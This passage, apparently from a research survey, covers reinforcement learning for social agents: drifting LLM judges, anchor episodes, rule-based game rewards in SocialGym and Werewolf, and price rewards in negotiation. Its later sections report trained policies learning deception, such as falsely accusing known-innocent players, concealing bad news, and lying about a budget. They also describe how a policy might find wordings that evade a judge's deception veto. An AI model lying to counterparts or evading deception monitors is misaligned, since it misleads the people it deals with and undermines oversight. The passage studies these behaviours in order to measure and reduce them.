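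Samples in the same batch can affect one another. Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 percent of those right after an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because rejecting a weak proposal leaves slightly stronger ones to come. The effect remained in all three judges tested after a statistical model accounted for each proposal's quality. A good sale could therefore receive a lower reward just because it followed another good sale.

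Batching also made judges worse in seven of eight settings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), lowering both accuracy and agreement between repeated calls. However, the effect of earlier verdicts may not grow with their number. *AMEL* (2026) found that the bias stayed about the same with anywhere from 5 to 50 earlier verdicts before an item.

There is much less evidence on whether a judge's standard shifts during one long conversation. In *MindEval*, scores fell considerably when conversations grew from 20 to 40 turns, but the models may have given worse support. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a measure of agreement in conversations between models rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 by turns 18 to 20, while rebuttals became rarer. A rising relationship score could therefore reflect a real change in the conversation rather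 than a shift in the judge's standard.

We can test for part of this effect by scoring the same late turn twice, once with only the dialogue in the prompt and once with the judge's scores for earlier turns included. Any consistent difference between the two results comes from those earlier scores.

### How normalisation hides drift

GRPO's advantages can't show whether a policy is improving, because they average zero in every group:

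$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i - \bar{r}\right) = 0$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose we have two groups of chair sales from different points in training:

| Goal scores | Mean score | Advantages | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | +1.63, 0, -0.82, -0.82 | 0 |
| 9, 7, 6, 6 | 7 | +1.63, 0, -0.82, -0.82 | 0 |

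The buyer has gained four points if the first group came earlier and lost four if the second did, but the advantages are identical in both cases. Their standard deviation doesn't show the change either, because it is always 1 unless all the scores tie. A curve of normalised rewards would look the same whether the buyer was improving, the buyer was getting worse or the judge was becoming more lenient.

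This doesn't make the training update wrong, since GRPO only uses how samples score relative to each other. But researchers also have to record the raw scores on each dimension, how much they vary within groups and how often all the samples in a group get the same score. The raw average shows that something has changed, but not whether it was the policy, the judge or the partner.

When scores are rescaled by the lowest and highest seen so far, one extreme score can change the rescaled values of the others. The fistfight mentioned earlier, which scored -5 on relationship, shrinks the differences between all the other relationship scores. If it happens partway through training, it also raises those scores. A 2 that became 0.67 before the fistfight becomes 0.875 after it, so an ordinary sale earns a higher reward than before. If the range of goal scores stays the same, relationship has three-eighths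 of its former influence compared with the goal.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling their labels before they train the reward model, so the constants can't change while the policy is learning. Researchers who update the constants should keep the raw scores so they can put old and new episodes on the same scale.

### Anchor episodes and other remedies

The simplest way to prevent judge drift is to use one fixed version for the whole run. With a hosted model, this depends on the provider. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable partway through the study. A provider can also change a service without changing its name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' scores over a month. The average difference between Mistral's scores on two days grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the days got further apart, mostly because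 of one system change. Researchers can avoid both problems by storing the exact weights of an open-weight judge, but they then have to run the model themselves.

Researchers can use anchor episodes to detect changes to the judge that its provider doesn't announce. These are finished episodes that they set aside before training and have the judge rescore at intervals. The transcripts never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

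Checking the anchors repeatedly with an ordinary significance test causes false alarms, because every check is another chance to be fooled by noise. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common version of this test raised an alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. With all scores rescaled from 0 to 1, let $y$ be the judge's new score for an anchor and $h$ the human score. To detect a harsher judge, we start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each rescored anchor by

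$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g), \qquad g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

where $q_0$ is the average of $g$ for the original judge and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches a value $K$ is at most $1/K$. Seven dimensions with two directions each require 14 bets, so an alarm at 280 keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, no matter how often we check. If the judge became 1.5 points harsher on a 10-point scale, $q_0 - g$ would average 0.075. With $\lambda = 1$ and no noise, the alarm would sound after 78 anchors.

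Li's method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. If the judge already scores every training episode, rescoring 100 anchors for every 10,000 episodes adds only 1 percent to the number of calls.

When researchers know that the judge's version has changed, they can compare both versions' scores on the same anchors. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100. Anchors can also correct a uniform shift. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points, and recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of this false decline.

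A change in the order of scores is harder to fix. For two of Zhang and Yang's version changes, a linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before adopting a new judge. They advise against using a judge whose scores bunch together. If the order has changed, they recommend rescoring old items or keeping the old judge. If only the average has moved, researchers can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the thresholds need more testing.

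The anchors should be social episodes of varying quality, because a judge can fail on one kind of text and not another. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly all proposals the same score but could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. Anchors from the start of training can't show how a reward model handles the policy's new behaviour, so researchers should add episodes from later policies while keeping the old ones.

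Having people rate the current policy's conversations is the most direct way to check its new behaviour, but it is expensive. Ten checkpoints would require 2,000 rated conversations at 200 per checkpoint, the number suggested earlier for telling two policies apart.

Frozen partners cost less. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, for example, keeps GPT-4o as the partner throughout its main experiments. But a policy trained against one fixed partner may learn to exploit that partner's weaknesses. It is safer to train with changing partners and use the frozen one only to measure progress.

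With saved transcripts and a frozen seller, we can work out why the buyer's average rose from 6 to 7. If today's judge gives the old transcripts an average of 6.4, the judge's leniency accounts for 0.4 points of the rise. If today's buyer then scores 6.7 against the old seller, the buyer's own improvement accounts for 0.3, and the change in the seller accounts for the remaining 0.3. The split can depend on the order in which we change the judge, buyer and seller, but this check needs only one extra set of conversations.

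## Game results as a reward in place of a judge

Most of the problems described so far come from having a language model judge how well someone behaved. In a game, the winner can be determined by the rules instead. Players of Werewolves argue, accuse and make promises in ordinary language, but a short program works out who won. The program always gives the same result for the same game, so its scoring never becomes more lenient, and a policy can't raise its score by padding its speeches.

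### SocialGym

He and colleagues built SocialGym so that a program can compute the outcome of every game and the games pose different social problems. Of its 22 games, six are simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, four involve sharing or trading resources, and four involve bluffing. In another six, some players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the last two are about forming alliances. The software extends SOTOPIA's turn-taking to more than two players and delivers each message to everyone, to one team or to a single player.

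Every model plays every role against the other models, and its results determine its Elo rating, as in chess. No model was best at everything. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games, so a single game is probably too narrow a measure of social skill.

Some games also penalise a bad social habit without anyone having to detect it, whereas a SOTOPIA judge can deduct points only for what it notices. In Chameleon, four players know a secret word and must hint at it without revealing it to the fifth, the Chameleon. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as their clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70 and 96 percent of their games, respectively. When the word had been named, a caught Chameleon guessed it and won 63 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when nobody had named it.

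### Training on wins and losses

In their training study, He and colleagues used the six hidden-role games, three for training and three held out for testing.

| Game | Use | What is hidden | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two of six players are werewolves | The werewolves equal or outnumber the villagers |
| Undercover | Training | Two of six players have a slightly different secret word | One of them survives to the last two |
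| Insider | Training | One of five players already knows the word the group must guess | The group guesses the word but not the insider |
| Spyfall | Held out | One of four players doesn't know the shared location | The spy survives to the last two |
| Resistance | Held out | Two of five players are spies who can sabotage missions | Three missions fail, or the group rejects five teams in a row |
| Chameleon | Held out | One of five players doesn't know the secret word | The group accuses someone else, or the caught Chameleon guesses the word |

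Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate the winners' turns in 292 episodes of the training games, played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement learning, it controlled one player, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as its teammates and Gemma-3-27B playing the opposing team.

Each update used 36 starting positions, with eight playthroughs of each forming a GRPO group. If we leave aside a penalty for replies that the game can't parse, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of the eight playthroughs that the policy won:

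$$\hat{A}_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{loss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With two wins in eight, each win gets +1.73 and each loss gets -0.58. Eight wins or eight losses provide no training signal.

Every turn in a playthrough gets the same advantage, as under the uniform rule that Yu and colleagues tested. That rule did worst in their experiments, probably because they had too little data. It may work better here because the 180 updates used 51,840 new playthroughs.

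He and colleagues tested the policy by having it control every player on one team against Gemma-3-27B, in 360 episodes of the training games and 360 of the held-out games. They also tested the untrained model with a strategy guide that GPT-5 had written for each game.

| Qwen3-4B | Wins, training games | Wins, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide | 41.7% | 42.8% |
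| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The gain on the training games recurred across runs and model sizes. A second run reached 81.4 percent, ten runs with a lighter recipe averaged 75.0 percent, and models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters also passed 80 percent.

The held-out gain is less certain, because the main result comes from the point in the run where the policy did best on the held-out games. The second run was at 38.1 percent after the same number of updates, slightly below where it started. The ten lighter runs ended at an average of 45.8 percent. About 6 points is therefore a safer estimate than 15 for the gain from this training in an unfamiliar game.

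The drop between 180 and 240 updates came mostly from the hidden side. At 180 updates, the policy playing as spies in Resistance sabotaged 98 percent of missions and won 52 of 60 episodes. At 240, it sabotaged 60 percent and won 27.

Results also depended on which seats the policy controlled during training. A policy that controlled its whole team did equally well on the training games but won only about 47 percent of held-out episodes. In self-play, where one policy controlled both teams, the policy improved just as fast at first, but near step 90 it collapsed and its replies ran on until they hit the length limit. Restarting the run didn't help.

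Even when the rules of a game decide the reward, a policy can learn to fool the other players. After 180 updates, its win rate on the hidden side had risen from 51.9 to 74.4 percent against Gemma, but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. On the majority side, its win rate against Qwen also improved, from 40.8 to 57.2 percent. The deception it learned therefore seems to be specific to Gemma, much as a buyer might learn the weaknesses of one simulated seller.

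### A test of the judge's scores

This training used no judge, so the policy had no incentive to raise a judge's scores. That makes the study a good test of SOTOPIA-EVAL. When the trained models played against nine other models, with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, goal scores rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points across the three model sizes, while believability scores fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

The rise in goal scores doesn't show much, because the judge could see from the transcript who had won. The fall in believability is more informative, since a halo effect from winning would have raised that score.

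The main cause was copied speech. In one game of Werewolves, a villager accused two other players of pushing the group to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation almost word for word. Shirley was one of them, and she referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Copying a teammate is an effective way to agree on a vote, but no real person would talk like this.

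He and colleagues checked this explanation in the main run, where GPT-6 Luna was the judge. They counted how often the judge's written reasons mentioned copying. Separately, a program counted speeches whose words overlapped by at least 60 percent with those of an earlier speech.

| | After imitation | 120 updates | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 6.52 | 5.48 | 5.97 | 6.52 |
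| Judge's reasons mention copying | 28% | 63% | 49% | 29% |
| Near-copies found by the program | 19% | 52% | 43% | 24% |

Believability fell as copying became more common and recovered as it became rarer, but copying probably explains only about half of the fall. Players the judge criticised for copying averaged 5.2 for believability, while the rest averaged 6.7. If the judge criticised another 35 percent of players for copying, the average would therefore drop by about 0.5 points, but it fell by 1.04 by step 120. The judge also complained more often about unnatural style and invalid actions.

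These results are a reason to monitor each dimension separately. Someone watching only the goal score would have thought everything was going well. The average of all seven dimensions would also have hidden the problem, since a gain of 0.6 on goal and a loss of 1.2 on believability lower it by less than 0.1. The drop in believability made the problem clear, and the judge's reasons suggested what to count. But believability was a useful check partly because it was not in the reward. A policy trained on it might have learned to copy in ways that the judge overlooks.

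Even so, the scores missed two other faults. By step 240 believability had fully recovered, although the policy was playing worse in unfamiliar games and reusing stock phrases. The share of its training-game speeches that reused a template from another game had doubled, from 9 to 18 percent. A judge that reads one transcript at a time can't detect repetition across transcripts. The social-rules scores, which were all 0, also did not reflect that the policy was accusing innocent players more often.

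### When wins and losses teach too little

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that win-or-loss rewards don't reliably teach social deduction. In each of six hidden-role games, the one player being trained received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended about where it began. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. The best result was in Secret Hitler, where it ended at about 0.63.

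The paper's explanation is that a win has too many causes to show which action to reinforce. A villager can reason well and still lose because the other villagers voted badly. An exception in Avalon supports this explanation. A policy trained only as the Assassin, who can win at the end by identifying a player called Merlin, improved steadily and learned to say little until the final guess. Because that guess largely settles the result, a win shows which action to reinforce.

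The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different conclusions. The policy used by He and colleagues had already been trained on winners' turns, and each of their groups replayed the same starting position, which removes the luck of the deal. They also tested the policy on a large fixed set of games, while the other study relied on noisy training curves for this comparison. No experiment shows which of these differences matters. The wide variation in He and colleagues' held-out results also suggests that rewarding wins does not reliably improve general skill.

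Rules can supply more detailed rewards, though. The simulator stores every hidden role, so it can check a player's stated suspicions against the actual roles and count how often others vote as the player intended. When the researchers rewarded accurate suspicions and influence over votes instead of wins, the win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 percent in Avalon.

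The win rate is a useful check because it was not the reward, but it isn't fully independent of the reward. The reward also included events such as voting out an opponent, and voting out every werewolf wins the game. In blinded ratings of complete games on a five-point scale, influence and coordination improved by 1.16 points but human-like play by only 0.36. As in He and colleagues' study, the policy improved much more at winning than at sounding like a person.

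### Prices as rewards

A negotiation over price has a scoreboard too. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained Qwen3-4B on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling without a judge. (They also call their method SocialRL, but it is different from Wang and colleagues'.) For items from Craigslist, the buyer's reward depends on where the price $p$ falls between the buyer's target $p_{\min}$ and the listing price $p_{\max}$:

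$$r_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

The formula caps the reward at 1 and never lets it fall below 0. In the chair sale, the target is 80 dollars and the listing price is 100, so our four purchases score as follows:

| Price | Judge's score | Advantage from judge | Price reward | Advantage from price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 dollars | 9 | +1.63 | 0.90 | +1.53 |
| 85 dollars | 7 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
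| 87 dollars | 6 | -0.82 | 0.65 | -0.65 |
| 88 dollars | 6 | -0.82 | 0.60 | -1.09 |

The price reward gives different scores to the two worst purchases, which the judge had scored the same, and it has no scoring noise. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the model's average reward on the Craigslist task rose from 0.318 to 0.583, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.577. The trained buyers also learned to open below their target price, which they did in 78 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent before training.

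*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, based on the buyer's budget and the seller's lowest acceptable price. Its 30-billion-parameter buyer improved its score from 0.01 to 0.77, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.40. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a seller who bargains with several buyers at once.

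The reward depends only on the price and on whether the buyer keeps to its budget and the required format, so it does not account for lying. In one sale, the buyer had a budget of 56 dollars but falsely told the seller that it could go no higher than 30, and it got the product for 30.

### Winning dishonestly

Hidden-role games require some deception, and in He and colleagues' main run, training shifted the policy toward accusations that couldn't be disproved from the game's record. The share of hidden-side speeches that accused a player the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent after imitation to 34 percent after 180 updates and 40 percent after 240. Statements the speaker knew to be false fell from 13 to 7 percent.

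A similar change appeared outside the games. He and colleagues tested the policy on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47 percent of conversations after imitation to 31 percent after 240 updates, but partial lies, such as concealing or dodging the facts, rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly.

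Negotiation rewards can also favour lying. *EvoEmo* (2025) selected sellers by their payoff and found that they made up "another interested buyer", the seller's version of our buyer's rival dealer. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between models and found that one extra lie per message relative to the other side was associated with a 3.2-point larger share of the gains, and a better relative reputation with a smaller share. These are correlations, but a reward based on the share alone would push a policy towards lying.

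Such pressure doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose employers would profit from denying customers what they were owed. It first checked that each agent knew what was owed, to avoid counting ignorance as lying. Rewards that favoured the business did not raise the rate of lying beyond noise, and training for honesty lowered it. Whether a result-based reward encourages dishonesty probably depends on how much the model gains by lying and how often it already lies.

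Most social interactions have no score. He et al. point out that there is no clear criterion for winning when people resolve a disagreement or build long-term trust. Their training study gives little reason to think that games can make up for this, since the gains across SocialGym came mainly from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, bargaining.

### Combining rules with a judge

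A mixed design can compute the reward from the game's rules and use the judge only to check how the policy earned it. In the most cautious version, researchers never train the policy on the judge's scores, but use them to decide when to stop training and which transcripts to read. The believability scores could have been used this way in the copying case.

A stronger version gives the judge a veto, so that a win earns nothing if the judge finds a serious lie. Suppose a policy wins a share $p$ of its games honestly and a share $q$ when it lies. The judge catches a share $d$ of the lies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest games. Lying then pays only if

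$$q(1-d) > p(1-f)$$

If lying raises the win rate from 50 to 60 percent and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of honest games, the judge only has to catch about 21 percent of lies to make honesty the better choice. Even a mediocre judge could do that if its misses were random. But if the policy finds a wording that the judge never catches, lying again earns more reward than honesty. This does less damage than when the judge supplies the whole reward, because a policy that gets past the veto earns nothing unless it also wins the game.

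The simulator can make the judge's task easier by providing the hidden facts. When He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label deceptive speech, it could see every player's role but not the game's result. They kept a label only if its supporting quote appeared word for word in the speech. In a check of 40 labels, all 16 for false accusations and white lies were correct. If the prompt included the buyer's real budget, the judge could check "I can go no higher" just as easily.

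*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs instead of by its wording. A language model estimates what the listener believes, and the score is the distance between those beliefs and the true facts. This score matched human judgements better than the other measures tested, and training against deception produced a model that deceived 77.6 percent less than other instruction-tuned models. In the chair sale, we could subtract this score from the price reward. A buyer that led the seller to wrongly believe there was a rival dealer would then lose reward, even if every sentence was technically true.

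Designers still have to decide which deceptions to veto or penalise. Vetoing every lie would make the werewolf role almost unplayable, so a blanket veto is better suited to negotiations, where an honest player can also do well. Once a judge can veto or penalise, the policy learns to evade it, so monitoring needs a different judge or human readers.
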